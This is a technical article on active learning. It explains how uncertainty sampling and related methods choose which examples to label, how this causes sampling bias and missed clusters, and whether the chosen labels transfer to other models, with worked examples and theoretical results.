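# Sampling bias and poor transferability of actively selected training labels

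## How a learner chooses which examples to have labelled

Active learning is a form of machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples a person should label. It is a type of supervised learning, which fits a model to examples labelled with the right answer, such as emails marked as spam or not. Examples tend to be easy to collect but slow to label. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) cites an estimate that marking the words in a speech recording can take ten times as long as the recording lasts, and marking the individual sounds 400 times as long. If some examples teach a model much more than others, a learner that finds them can reach a given accuracy with fewer labels. But the labelled set then depends on what one model found hard while it was learning. As a result, the learner can overlook part of what it is supposed to learn, and the labelled examples can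 suit the model that chose them better than they suit other models trained on them later.

### The loop

Most applied work starts from a pool, a large collection of real but unlabelled examples, because examples that a learner makes up itself can be impossible for people to label. Settles recounts an attempt with handwritten characters in which many of the images the network generated contained no symbol that the human labellers could recognise.

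A person first labels a few examples from the pool, usually chosen at random, to form the seed set. The learner fits a model to them and uses it to score each unlabelled example by how useful its label would probably be. The person labels the top-scoring examples, and the learner refits the model to all the labels so far. It then rescores the remaining examples, since one that was hard for the previous model may be easy for the new one. If D(t) is the labelled set after round t and C(t) is the batch chosen next, then D(t+1) = D(t) ∪ C(t). The learner never removes examples from the set, so an odd choice in an early round stays in the training data.

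The seed set is small. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2018) used 2.5% of the pool in its experiments. The loop has no built-in stopping point. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who work on language processing and collected details of 33 annotation projects run since 2020; 39% stopped because money or time ran out.

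### Scoring the pool

The most common score is the current model's uncertainty about an example's class. Uncertainty sampling, which Lewis and Gale (1994) named in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, selects the example with the highest score for labelling. With two classes, this is the example whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. With three or more, uncertainty can be defined in more than one way, and Settles lists three definitions in use.

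If a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, least confidence is the chance that the top class is wrong, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The margin is the gap between the top two classes, 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and a smaller margin means more uncertainty. Entropy, −Σ p log p, uses the whole distribution. With natural logarithms it is 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03, close to the three-class maximum of log 3 ≈ 1.10, which occurs when all three classes are equally likely.

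A second example, with probabilities 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01, shows that the choice of score can matter:

| Score | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.49, 0.01 | Which goes to the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence (highest wins) | 0.50 | 0.50 | tie |
| Margin (lowest wins) | 0.20 | 0.01 | the second |
| Entropy (highest wins) | 1.03 | 0.74 | the first |

When there are only two classes, the three scores always pick the same example. For three or more classes, Settles found that empirical comparisons gave mixed results. He suggests entropy when the quality of the predicted probabilities matters, and the other two scores, especially the margin, when only the number of wrong answers matters.

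All three scores have a weakness, which is that they come from the probabilities of a single model. *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, 2011) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. A model that has learned everything about this coin always predicts heads, is wrong on 45% of flips, and gains nothing from another label, yet uncertainty sampling would keep ranking such flips near the top of the pool. The opposite error is more serious for what follows. A model that has seen three examples of some kind of text may assign a probability of 0.99 to the wrong class because of one badly estimated parameter, and the example will look certain on every score in the table. Lewis and Gale had already listed underestimated uncertainty as a theoretical failing of relying on one classifier.

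Query by committee replaces the single model with several and picks the examples on which they disagree. The models are all fitted to the labels so far but made to differ. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) says this can be done by varying their starting weights, settings or subsets of the data. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan describe a simple version in which the committee is two rules drawn at random from the version space, the set of candidate rules still consistent with the labels so far. The learner requests a label whenever the two rules give different answers.

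With a larger committee, the learner needs a measure of disagreement. One common choice is vote entropy, which applies the entropy formula to each class's share of the vote. If ten members split 5, 3 and 2 over three classes, the vote entropy is 1.03, the same as above. Another measure averages the Kullback-Leibler divergence between each member's prediction and the committee's mean prediction. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another.

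Practitioners still mostly use a single model to choose examples. Uncertainty sampling was the dominant strategy in the 33 projects that Romberg and colleagues collected, despite three decades of alternatives, and they note that it also performs strongly in published experiments.

### What a well-chosen label can save

The advantage of choosing which examples to label is easiest to see when each example is a number and the correct label is "−" below some unknown threshold and "+" above it. A learner needs about 1/ε labels on randomly drawn examples to be wrong on at most a fraction ε of future cases, because it relies on chance to get examples close to the threshold.

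A learner that can choose which examples to have labelled needs far fewer labels. It collects 1/ε unlabelled examples, sorts them, and asks about the middle one. If the answer is "+", everything above the middle must also be "+", so it next asks about the 25th percentile; if the answer is "−", it next asks about the 75th. Each answer halves the range in which the threshold can lie, so this binary search needs only about log₂(1/ε) labels. In Dasgupta's example in *Two faces of active learning*, random sampling needs a million labels and binary search needs about 20.

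The learner infers the other 999,980 labels, and the inference is sound only because the labels contain no mistakes and a single threshold separates the two classes. Active learning does not reduce the number of labels this much on every more complex problem, even without noise. For linear classifiers, which separate the classes with a line or plane, Settles reports a worst case in which an active learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels, the same as a learner that picks examples at random.

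On real data the gains are less regular but can be large. In an example from Settles, a classifier separating baseball posts from hockey posts reached 81% accuracy after 30 labels chosen by uncertainty and 73% after 30 chosen at random. Lewis and Gale reported a much larger gain. They sorted newswire titles into ten topics, none of which covered more than one title in 200. For each topic they started with three titles known to belong to it. Uncertainty sampling then chose four more to label in each of 249 rounds, for 999 labels in all. Random sampling usually needed 100,000 labels or more to do as well, and sometimes 500 times as many as uncertainty sampling.

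That factor of 500 overstates the advantage of choosing examples. In six of the ten topics, the classifier trained on 999 chosen titles also beat the one trained on the full set of 319,463, which Lewis and Gale took as a sign that their training method made poor use of large samples. Random sampling also works worst for rare classes. If one text in 1,000 belongs to the class, 500 randomly chosen texts will include no member of it about 61% of the time, and a classifier can hardly learn a class without an example. The advantage is more modest when the two classes are equal in size, as with baseball and hockey.

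### Why the chosen set stops resembling the pool

A random seed set roughly represents the pool, but the examples the learner adds do not. In the search along the line, every question after the first five falls inside a stretch that holds 1/32 of the examples, so 15 of the 20 labels come from about 3% of the population. The search works because those labels are so concentrated, but the concentration also makes the labelled set unrepresentative.

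Sampling bias is the difference between the distribution of the chosen examples and that of the cases the model will be used on. It matters because much of the theory behind supervised learning assumes that the two are the same. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, explain where this assumption enters. Training minimises the average loss on the M labelled examples, (1/M) Σ L(yₘ, f(xₘ)), where L measures how bad the prediction f(xₘ) is when the true label is yₘ. This average is used to estimate the average loss over the whole population, which nobody can compute. The estimate is correct on average when the examples are drawn at random, but generally not when the learner chooses them. Training then optimises the wrong quantity, though Farquhar and colleagues also find that the bias can sometimes help neural networks.

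The same bias distorts estimates of a model's error. If a model is right on 95% of the population but only half the cases near its boundary, and an annotator labels only those cases, the estimated error rate is 50% instead of 5%. The estimate can also be too low, because a region without labels adds nothing to the measured error, however badly the model does there. Lewis and Gale left open how a person could judge from such a sample when to stop labelling.

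Random sampling avoids these difficulties, which is one reason it is the baseline that active learning has to beat. It can still miss a group by chance, but the probability of that can be calculated in advance. If a group makes up 5% of a large pool, 100 randomly chosen examples will all fall outside it with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The same calculation doesn't work for uncertainty sampling, because whether it selects any examples from the group depends on what the model already predicts for them.

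To compare the two methods, experimenters train the same kind of model on equal numbers of chosen and random labels and test both models on a random set kept apart from the pool. Lowell and colleagues averaged ten such runs, each with its own seed set. This is a sensible precaution because Lewis and Gale had found that an unrepresentative start could considerably delay the discovery of further members of the class. Someone running a live project can seldom make this comparison, since labelling the random examples would use up the labelling effort that choosing examples was meant to save.

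### Two questions, and two roles for a model

Does the learner see the whole concept? And do its labels help another model?

A learner can achieve higher average accuracy than random sampling and still miss part of the concept. It can refine one stretch of its boundary while never querying a group of similar examples elsewhere, which it then mislabels with high confidence. Such a group is a missed cluster. Dasgupta gives a case in which querying at the boundary never finds the missed cluster, however many labels the learner requests.

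In the loop described so far, the same model chooses the examples and is trained on their labels. Lowell and colleagues separate these roles. The acquisition model is the one whose uncertainty decided which examples a person labelled, and the successor model is a different one later trained on those labels. Textbook active learning has no successor model, but real projects often do, because hand-made labels are expensive enough to keep and better models keep arriving. A team that labelled its data with the help of a 2018 network has good reason to replace the network and keep the labels.

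For speed, a project can use one model to choose examples and another to learn from them. The model that chooses is retrained after every batch while an annotator waits, so a small one is preferable, but the finished application may need the strongest model available. *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (2022) proposes choosing examples with DistilBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT, and training a more powerful model, ELECTRA, on them. The same paper describes training different models on one annotated dataset as common practice.

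Labels chosen for one model may not carry over to another, because a case that is hard for one may be easy for the other. The classifiers that Lowell and colleagues compare include a support vector machine that registers which words a text contains but ignores their order, and a recurrent network that reads the words in sequence. A review that runs "not bad, not boring, not too long" could be hard for the support vector machine to classify but easy for the network to classify as favourable. If the support vector machine selects the examples, the annotator spends time on that review, and sentences that would have helped train the network may stay unlabelled. A random sample favours neither model. Labels are reusable if they train a given later model better than the same number of random labels would, and Settles could already cite published cases where they did and others where they did not.

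Sampling bias and poor transferability are connected. The chosen labels give a successor model no more information about a missed cluster than they gave the acquisition model, so the successor can get the cluster right only if it happens to generalise differently. Practitioners report both problems. When Romberg and colleagues asked what had made active learning less effective than intended, sampling bias and the mutual dependence of dataset and model each drew 15%, behind the lack of suitable tools (24%) and the effort of setting up (21%). The respondents were volunteers, and the organisers had written directly to several hundred researchers who had published on active learning, so these figures are better evidence that the problems occur than of how often they do.

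## Mathematical analysis of how a learner overlooks part of a concept

The standard example of a missed cluster has only one feature, so every data point lies on a line. Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, put the data in four groups along this line, here called A, B, C and D from left to right. They restrict the learner to thresholds that label everything to their left "−" and everything to their right "+". The table gives the groups' labels and the errors two thresholds make on them.

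| Group | Share of data | True labels | Errors at w, in the middle of C | Errors at w*, between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | all − | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5% | all + | 5% | 0 |
| C | 5% | left half −, right half + | 0 | 2.5% |
| D | 45% | all + | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 5% | 2.5% |

No threshold classifies every example correctly, because the "+" examples in B lie to the left of the "−" examples in C. The best threshold is w*, with an error of 2.5%.

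The learner starts with a few random labels, which probably come from A and D because those groups hold 90% of the data. It puts its first boundary between them, inside C, and queries the nearest unlabelled example, which is also in C. The new label moves the boundary slightly, but the boundary and all later queries stay in C. The learner converges to w, with an error of 5%. It never queries B because B lies well to the left of the boundary, where "−" appears to be a safe prediction.

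The learner cannot detect the problem from the labels it collects. It has seen "−" in A and the left half of C, and "+" in D and the right half of C. The threshold w fits all of these labels, so the training error stays at zero however long the learner continues.

Statisticians call a learner consistent if, as the number of labels grows without limit, its error approaches the lowest error that any of its candidate rules can achieve. The learner above is not consistent, since its error approaches 5% and one of its candidate rules achieves 2.5%. A learner that picks the threshold with the fewest mistakes on randomly chosen labels is consistent. On 500 random labels, w* makes fewer mistakes than w in about 98% of runs, and that percentage approaches 100 with more labels.

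### How large a seed set has to be

One seed from B can prevent the failure. If the seeds include a "+" from B and nothing from the left half of C, the best-fitting threshold moves to the left of that "+", and the later queries lead to w*. The chance that n random seeds all miss B is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 60% for 10 seeds and 36% for 20. At least 59 seeds are needed to bring it below 5%. The chance that every seed comes from A or D, as in the example above, is 0.9ⁿ, or 35% for 10 seeds and 12% for 20.

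A seed set needs roughly 3/p examples for a 95% chance of including at least one member of a group with share p of the data, so a group with a 1% share needs 299. The chance of missing a group also rises with the number of groups. If a concept has ten separate groups of 5% each, a seed set of 59 misses at least one of them about 40% of the time. Dasgupta and Hsu expect the problem to be worse in high dimensions for a similar reason, since there are more places where such a group could be missed.

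### When the same querying succeeds

In this example, the learner overlooks part of the concept only if it judges its confidence from a single best rule and none of its available rules fits all the data.

To see why the second condition matters, suppose the labels in C are all "+", so that w* makes no mistakes. The seeds again come only from A and D. The learner's first query, in C, returns "+". Everything to the right of a "+" must also be "+", so the boundary moves left, towards A. Later queries move it through the rest of C and then through B, until it reaches the gap between A and B. Leaving B out of the seed set therefore does no harm in this case.

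With the original labels, a query in the left half of C returns "−". The learner concludes that everything further left, including B, is also "−". This would follow if one threshold fitted all the data, but here the conclusion is false, and the learner never collects the label that would reveal the error.

With more than one feature, a badly placed boundary can mislead the learner in other ways. *k-Volume* (2026) illustrates a case in which the model already classifies only the examples nearest the boundary correctly. Uncertainty sampling then selects these examples for labeling and skips the misclassified ones further away, because the model is confident about them.

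### Querying wherever the candidate rules disagree

Dasgupta's *Recent advances in active learning* lists three ways to manage sampling bias: give every example a label, whether requested or inferred; use importance weights to correct for uneven selection; or control the regions from which the learner samples.

The oldest method in the first category is CAL, named after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner. Examples arrive one at a time, and the learner keeps the whole version space instead of one best rule. If the rules in the version space disagree about a new example, the learner requests its label and discards the rules that got it wrong. If they all agree, it infers the label. A program can do this without listing the rules. It tries to fit one rule with the new example marked "+" and another with it marked "−", and requests the label only if both attempts succeed.

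After the learner receives seed examples from A and D, the version space contains every threshold between those two groups. These thresholds disagree about both B and C, so CAL requests the label of the first example that arrives from either group.

However, CAL assumes that some rule fits all the data, and no rule does in the four-group example. If an example from B arrives before any from the left half of C, its "+" rules out every threshold to its right, and CAL ends up at w*. If an example from the left half of C arrives first, its "−" rules out every threshold to its left. The remaining thresholds all label B as "−", so CAL stops requesting labels from B and ends up at w. This happens in one run out of three, because B holds 5% of the data and the left half of C holds 2.5%. Keeping the version space helps, but the learner also has to allow for labels that its best rule gets wrong.

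Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni (2007), in *A general agnostic active learning algorithm*, add this allowance. "Agnostic" here means that the algorithm does not assume a perfect rule exists. The algorithm, known as DHM, handles each new example x as follows:

1. It finds the rule with the fewest mistakes on the requested labels among those that label x "+", and does the same among those that label x "−". Both rules must agree with every label that the algorithm has inferred so far.
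2. It compares the error rates of the two rules on all the examples seen so far. If the difference exceeds a margin Δ, it gives x the label from the better rule without asking.
3. Otherwise it requests the label.

The margin reflects how far an error rate measured on n examples could be from the true one, and it shrinks as n grows. A single "−" from C therefore no longer determines the labels in B. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every inferred label agrees with the best rule, so the algorithm never discards that rule.

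An inferred label can still be false. In the example, DHM eventually labels the left half of C "+" because w* does. This does not distort the choice between thresholds, because all the thresholds still being considered agree on the inferred label, so a wrong label changes their error rates by the same amount. But a more flexible model that could have learned the "−" region in C would learn the mistakes instead if someone later trained it on these labels.

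### What this caution costs

DHM needs many examples before it can infer a label instead of requesting it. In the four-group example, the best threshold that labels a given member of B "+" beats the best one that labels it "−" by at most 2.5 percentage points. Δ, computed with Dasgupta and colleagues' general formula and a permitted failure probability of 5%, falls below 2.5 points only after about 62,000 examples. Until then DHM must request every label in B and in the left half of C, about 4,700 in total. A random sample of 500 is usually enough to rank the two thresholds correctly, though without the same guarantee.

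A margin designed for thresholds would be smaller, and the algorithm works with any valid margin. Dasgupta notes that tight margins exist only for a few simple kinds of rule, including thresholds. For other rules, margins can be so loose that the learner requests far too many labels. Even so, DHM never needs many more labels than the standard guarantee for random sampling requires.

The number of labels that active learning saves depends on the disagreement coefficient, θ, which measures how widely nearly correct rules differ from one another. For a given r, the nearly correct rules are those that disagree with the best rule on at most a fraction r of the data. θ is the share of the data on which at least one of these rules disagrees with the best one, divided by r, at the value of r that makes this ratio largest. For thresholds, the nearly correct rules lie within a share r of the data on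 either side of the best one, so the share is 2r and θ = 2. For lines or planes through the origin, with data spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, θ is at most π√d.

The known guarantees below omit constants and minor logarithmic factors. Here ε is the amount by which the learned rule's error may exceed ν, the error of the best rule. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the set of rules is and equals 1 for thresholds.

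| Situation | Labels with disagreement-based querying | Labels with random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Some rule fits everything | θd log(1/ε), with CAL | d/ε |
| The best rule has error ν | θ(d log²(1/ε) + dν²/ε²), with DHM | d/ε + dν/ε² |

Suppose the best threshold has an error of 2.5% and the learner's error should be within 0.5 percentage points of that. The term that depends on ν is then 2 × 25 = 50 for DHM and 1,000 for random sampling. DHM's term is 20 times smaller, but the omitted constants produced the 62,000 examples above. The ν²/ε² term is also unavoidable, since for any set of rules there are data on which every active learner needs at least that many labels, up to a constant.

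For some concepts θ is very large. Dasgupta shows that when the positive examples occupy a single interval on the line, θ is at least one divided by the interval's share of the data, so an interval with 1% of the data gives a θ of at least 100. Until the learner happens to hit the interval, it has no reason to request labels in one place more than another, so a small isolated region takes many labels to find, even for a method that is guaranteed not to overlook it. In an experiment by Dasgupta and colleagues, the interval covered 20% of the line and 10% of the labels were wrong. DHM requested 2,141 labels from 10,000 examples. The first 400 requests were spread along the whole line, and later ones concentrated near the two ends of the interval.

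DHM also requires heavy computation because it has to find the rule with the fewest mistakes twice for each new example. For lines and planes in many dimensions, this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general. Dasgupta also ran a ten-dimensional simulation with an idealised margin, which nobody could use in practice because it requires knowing the best rule's mistakes in advance. Even with this margin, choosing examples gave no advantage until the error had fallen to about 8%. Over the last three percentage points, 50 requested labels did as well as about 500 random ones.

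### Querying by cluster

Dasgupta and Hsu's own remedy is hierarchical sampling. Before the learner requests any labels, a program sorts the pool into a tree of clusters, with the whole pool at the top and individual examples at the bottom. The learner can choose a cluster, but the annotator labels an example drawn at random from it. The labels from a cluster are therefore a fair sample of that cluster, and if the learner later splits it, the labels in each part are a fair sample of that part.

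In the four-group example, the learner starts with the whole pool and soon finds that its labels are mixed. It moves down the tree to two clusters, one containing A and B and the other containing C and D. It then picks clusters with probability proportional to their size times an upper bound on their error, where the error is the share of examples that differ from the cluster's majority label. Once D is its own cluster and its labels are repeatedly "+", the learner rarely requests more labels from it.

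The upper bound keeps the learner from overlooking B. Suppose the first ten labels from the cluster containing A and B are all "−", which happens 35% of the time because B makes up a tenth of that cluster. The bound on the cluster's error is then still about 1/10, so the learner keeps sampling there. It can become confident about a region only by collecting random labels from it, whereas uncertainty sampling became confident about B from labels in C.

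When the labels run out, the learner gives each cluster the majority label of its sample. If the tree contains m almost pure clusters, the learner needs a number of labels roughly proportional to m to label the pool almost correctly. In the example, five pure clusters (A, B, D and the two halves of C) are enough. Any kind of model can then learn from the labelled pool. The pool's labels could all be correct, whereas the best threshold mislabels 2.5% of the data.

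This method depends on clusters that match the classes. On handwritten digits they matched fairly well, and 400 labels were enough to find a set of clusters that mislabelled about 12% of the images. On newsgroup posts, clusters based on raw word counts were poor, so Dasgupta and Hsu had to try other representations of the text.

The learner can also waste labels on a cluster that it cannot improve. Dasgupta and Hsu give an example with two clusters of equal size, one with 5% minority labels and the other with 50%. The learner samples the second cluster ten times as often as the first. Random sampling does better if splitting the second cluster never makes it purer, while splitting the first would remove all its errors. Dasgupta and Hsu show that this harm is limited. The learner either samples the improvable region at least half as often as random sampling would, or already has an error at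 most about twice that of the best set of clusters.

Hierarchical sampling was most useful for finding rare classes. In a dataset of 43,500 space shuttle records, the smallest of seven classes had about six records (0.014%). Random sampling needed more than 8,000 labels to find at least one example of every class, while hierarchical sampling needed 880.

### Uncertainty sampling as descent on the error rate

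Uncertainty sampling has no guarantee of this kind, but it sometimes beats methods that have one. In the digits experiment, it overtook hierarchical sampling after about 2,000 labels. Its error seemed to fall below that of a model trained on all 10,000 labels, which Dasgupta and Hsu attributed to "fortunate sampling bias".

Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*, explain how the same bias can help in one run and hurt in another. People usually care about the zero-one loss, the share of examples a model gets wrong. Minimising it directly is too hard, so training minimises a smoother substitute such as the logistic loss, which also depends on how wrong each prediction is. The substitute is convex, or bowl-shaped, so training can find its lowest point, but the model with the lowest substitute loss may not make the fewest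 errors.

Suppose the learner adds one labelled example z and refits the model. The old parameters θ already minimised the loss on the old examples, so only the new example changes them. The change is −P⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ), where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on the new example and P is a matrix that describes the curvature of the total loss. A gradient multiplied by a matrix like P⁻¹ is called "preconditioned".

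When the boundary moves slightly, only the examples it crosses change their predicted class, so the slope of the error rate depends entirely on examples at the boundary. Uncertainty sampling selects these same examples. The substitute loss is also almost a straight line near the boundary, so each example there has about the same influence on where the boundary moves.

The average gradient from a chosen example is η∇Zᵣ(θ), where η is a positive number and Zᵣ is a slightly smoothed version of the error rate. Uncertainty sampling therefore moves the model downhill, on average, on the smoothed error rate, whereas random sampling moves it downhill on the substitute loss. This happens even though the program still minimises the substitute loss at every step of uncertainty sampling.

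Mussmann and Liang explain Dasgupta and Hsu's four-group example by noting that the error rate has more than one local minimum, so a learner that moves toward lower error can settle in the wrong one. The error is 2.5% when the threshold lies between A and B. It rises to 7.5% between B and C, falls to 5% in the middle of C, rises again to 7.5% at the right edge of C and reaches 52.5% beyond D. A learner that starts in C therefore moves closer to the 5% minimum as it gets more labels, not to the 2.5% minimum between A and B.

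They also built a two-dimensional example with four clusters, containing about 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the data. The error rate has four local minima, and at each one a straight boundary misclassifies one cluster. Logistic regression trained on random examples has an error of about 20%. Uncertainty sampling started from one example per class and ended with an error near 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on which two examples those were.

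Mussmann and Liang's account offers another explanation for why training on the titles Lewis and Gale selected often beat training on their full set. They argue that selecting examples can lead to a lower error than training on everything, because it steers the model towards fewer errors instead of a lower surrogate loss.

The unlucky starts were more common on real data. Mussmann and Liang ran uncertainty sampling 2,860 times on 22 datasets, with seed sets of 2 to 7,000 examples, and each run continued until it found no new examples to label. On most datasets, uncertainty sampling had a higher average final error than random sampling for most seed sizes. Both its average error and the spread between runs fell as the seed set grew. These final errors do not measure how quickly each method improves when labels are scarce, and that scarcity is the usual reason for choosing which examples to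 label.

The theory also supports larger seed sets. The proof that each step moves in a direction that lowers the error rate needs strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps the model from changing too much. Mussmann and Liang interpret this as requiring a seed set that grows at least as fast as n^(2/3), where n is the total number of labels. For 1,000 labels, that means on the order of 100 seeds, although the theorem does not fix the constant. Even then, the proof shows only that the learner approaches a point where the error rate is flat, which can be a local minimum with a higher error rate than the best possible. The proof also assumes a convex loss, so it does not cover neural networks.

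### Later results on convergence

*Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Active Learning* (2025) proves that an upper bound on the model's uncertainty falls faster when the learner queries the most uncertain examples than when it samples at random. But low uncertainty does not imply low error. In the four-group example, for instance, the learner was confident about B from the beginning but wrong about all of it.

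Other results concern the model's performance. In *Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, Raj and Bach (2021) prove a convergence rate for a version of uncertainty sampling when a line or plane separates the classes perfectly, and they extend their analysis to noisy labels. Their learner requests each label with a probability that falls as the example gets further from the boundary but never reaches zero, so it does not always choose the most uncertain example.

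*Understanding Uncertainty Sampling via Equivalent Loss* (Liu and Li, 2023) shows that a learner that queries selectively behaves, on average, as if it were minimising a different loss, which the paper calls the equivalent loss. This is because, if the learner requests a label with probability U, the example's average effect on the model's update is U times its usual effect. If the equivalent loss is convex, every local minimum is also a global minimum. Liu and Li then prove an upper bound on the error that is no larger than the corresponding bound for random sampling with the same expected number of labels. The actual error could still be higher than with random sampling, because the result compares only the bounds.

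Whether the equivalent loss is convex depends on how quickly the query probability falls as the learner's confidence rises. Suppose a logistic model gives the wrong class a probability of 0.99. If that example is labeled, the gradient of its loss with respect to the logit has magnitude 0.99, compared with 0.5 for an example on the decision boundary. If the query probability equals the least-confidence score, the expected magnitudes become 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.01 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The confident mistake then has about 1/25 of the boundary example's expected effect, instead of about twice its effect. The equivalent loss is therefore not convex, and Liu and Li's bound does not apply to logistic loss with least-confidence sampling.

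Raj and Bach's rule behaves better. It requests a label with probability 1/(1 + μ|s|), where s is the model's score for the example (zero on the boundary) and μ controls how fast the probability falls as |s| grows. They pair it with a loss whose gradient with respect to s has size 2(1 + |s|) on a misclassified example. With μ = 1, the expected size of the gradient, which is the label probability times the gradient size, is 2 for every misclassified example, however confident the model is. A group like B would then keep its influence on the model, because each of the rare labels it receives counts for more. For μ above 1, the influence shrinks with distance from the boundary and the guarantee no longer holds.

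The loop described earlier usually queries the most uncertain example each time. This amounts to a sharp cut-off, with no queries beyond a certain distance from the boundary, so a group that the model confidently misclassifies has no influence on it. Liu and Li cite a 2022 analysis by Tifrea and colleagues in which this kind of querying does worse than random sampling in high dimensions.

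## Mathematical analysis of reweighting and of reuse by other models

The guarantees so far concern the model that chooses the labels. For a successor model, the test is the comparison with random labels introduced earlier. Katrin Tomanek stated it formally in her 2010 thesis, and van Tulder and Loog (2022), in *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, apply it to averages over many runs. Let A be a set of labels that an acquisition model chose, R a random set of the same size, and T the method that trains the successor. The labels in A are reusable by that successor if

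E[perf(T(A))] > E[perf(T(R))],

where perf is performance on a held-out test set and E is the average over runs. Without the average, one lucky random sample could decide the matter.

Labels can pass this test even if the successor would have learned more from labels it selected itself. Suppose the successor averages 90% accuracy when trained on labels it selected, 84% when trained on labels the acquisition model selected, and 82% when trained on random labels. The acquisition model's labels are then reusable, even though the successor is six points less accurate with them than with its own.

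Earlier experiments with pairs of models gave mixed results. Van Tulder and Loog point out that these experiments all used uncertainty sampling, which does not correct its own sampling bias. A method that does correct it might produce labels that other models can use.

### Weighting each label by its chance of selection

*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) describes such a method. As each example x arrives, the learner sets a probability Pₓ, always above zero, and requests the label with that probability. If it requests the label, it stores the labelled example with an importance weight of 1/Pₓ. A labelled example that had a one-in-ten chance of selection therefore counts ten times, which makes up for similar examples that the learner skipped.

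Let Q be 1 if the learner requests the label y of example x and 0 otherwise. The weighted error of a rule h is the average of (Q/P) · 1[h(x) ≠ y] over all the examples seen, where 1[h(x) ≠ y] equals 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct prediction. Averaging over the coin toss gives

E[(Q/P) · 1[h(x) ≠ y]] = (P/P) · 1[h(x) ≠ y] = 1[h(x) ≠ y].

Each example therefore contributes, on average, what it would if the learner had requested every label. This makes the estimate unbiased for any h and any way of setting P, as long as P is never zero and does not depend on the label the learner has yet to see.

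In the four-group example, even occasional weighted labels from B would therefore reveal, on average, that w* is better than w.

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a single run. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford call this variance the biggest challenge for their method. They prove that if P never falls below a fixed minimum p, the learner converges to its best available rule, but the number of labels it needs is only guaranteed to be at most 2/p² times the number ordinary supervised learning needs. For p = 0.1, that is a factor of 200. They get a much better bound by setting P to the largest difference in loss, on the current example, between any two rules still under consideration. This requires keeping track of that set of rules, called the version space, which is impractical for many kinds of model.

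### Setting the probability from an error gap

*Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) describes an algorithm that does not use a version space. When a new example x arrives, the learner finds the rule with the lowest weighted error so far. It then finds the rule with the lowest weighted error among those that give x the opposite label, and computes the difference G between the two errors.

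If the gap is small, the labels collected so far barely favour one prediction for x over the other, so the learner requests the label with probability 1. If the gap is large, the learner would have to accept a much worse rule to change its prediction for x, so the label is unlikely to matter and the learner requests it with low probability. The probability also falls as examples accumulate, because the same gap is then based on more evidence.

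Leaving out some constants, the learner requests a label with probability P = min{1, (1/G² + 1/G) · c}, where G is the gap. Here c = C₀ log k/(k − 1), k is the number of examples seen, and C₀ controls how freely the learner requests labels. When c has fallen to 0.001, the learner always requests a label if the gap is below about 3 percentage points. The probability is 11% if the gap is 10 points and 3% if it is 20 points.

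Unlike DHM, the 2010 algorithm never fills in a label itself, so a successor trained on its output does not inherit mistakes from inferred labels. After n examples, the learned rule has roughly the same error bound as a rule trained on n randomly chosen, labeled examples. The expected number of labels the algorithm requests is at most about 2θνn plus a term that grows more slowly than n, where θ is the disagreement coefficient and ν is the error of the best rule. For a threshold with θ = 2 and ν = 2.5%, the first term is 10% of the examples. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) derives new guarantees of this kind for the weighted scheme.

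### The claim of reuse and the case against it

Beygelzimer and colleagues presented their 2010 algorithm partly as a way to make labels reusable. They wrote that labels from a version-space method "may not be freely re-used" with a different kind of model, whereas their weighted labels give unbiased error estimates even for rules that the acquisition model cannot represent. The one-line calculation above supports the claim about weighted labels, since it places no restriction on h. Langford and others later listed reusability among the method's "fringe benefits" in a presentation.

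Van Tulder and Loog reply that unbiased estimates do not make labels reusable when labels are limited. An active learner saves labels by sampling some part of the data less than random sampling would. Almost any part of the data is important to some model, so some later model would have learned more from a random sample. They conclude that universal reusability is impossible.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 cases lie near the acquisition model's boundary and that the learner always queries them. It queries the other 800 with probability 0.1. On average it requests 200 + 80 = 280 labels. Now take a region with 50 of the 800 cases, 5% of the total:

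| | Weighted active learning | 280 random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of labels near the boundary | 200 | 56 |
| Average number of labels in the region | 5 | 14 |
| Average estimate of the region's size (true size 50) | 50 | 50 |
| Standard deviation of that estimate | 21 | 11 |
| Chance that one half of the region gets no label | 14% | about 0.05% |

The weights restore the region's mass, since five labels with a weight of 10 count as 50 cases, but they can't make up for parts of the region that have no labels. If the two halves of the region belong to different classes, a successor model needs labels from both, and in 14% of runs one half has none.

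The weights also add variance. A common measure of the effective size of a weighted sample is (Σw)²/Σw², which here is 1,000²/8,200, or about 122. The 280 labels therefore estimate an average unrelated to the boundary about as precisely as 122 equally weighted labels would.

In their proof, Beygelzimer and colleagues show that if the learned rule and the best rule disagree about an example, the learner had at least an even chance of querying it. But the protection is limited because both rules come from the acquisition model's own class. Where the good rules in that class all agree, the learner may query rarely, leaving few labels for a successor whose best rule is different there.

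### Does unequal sampling have to hurt some successor?

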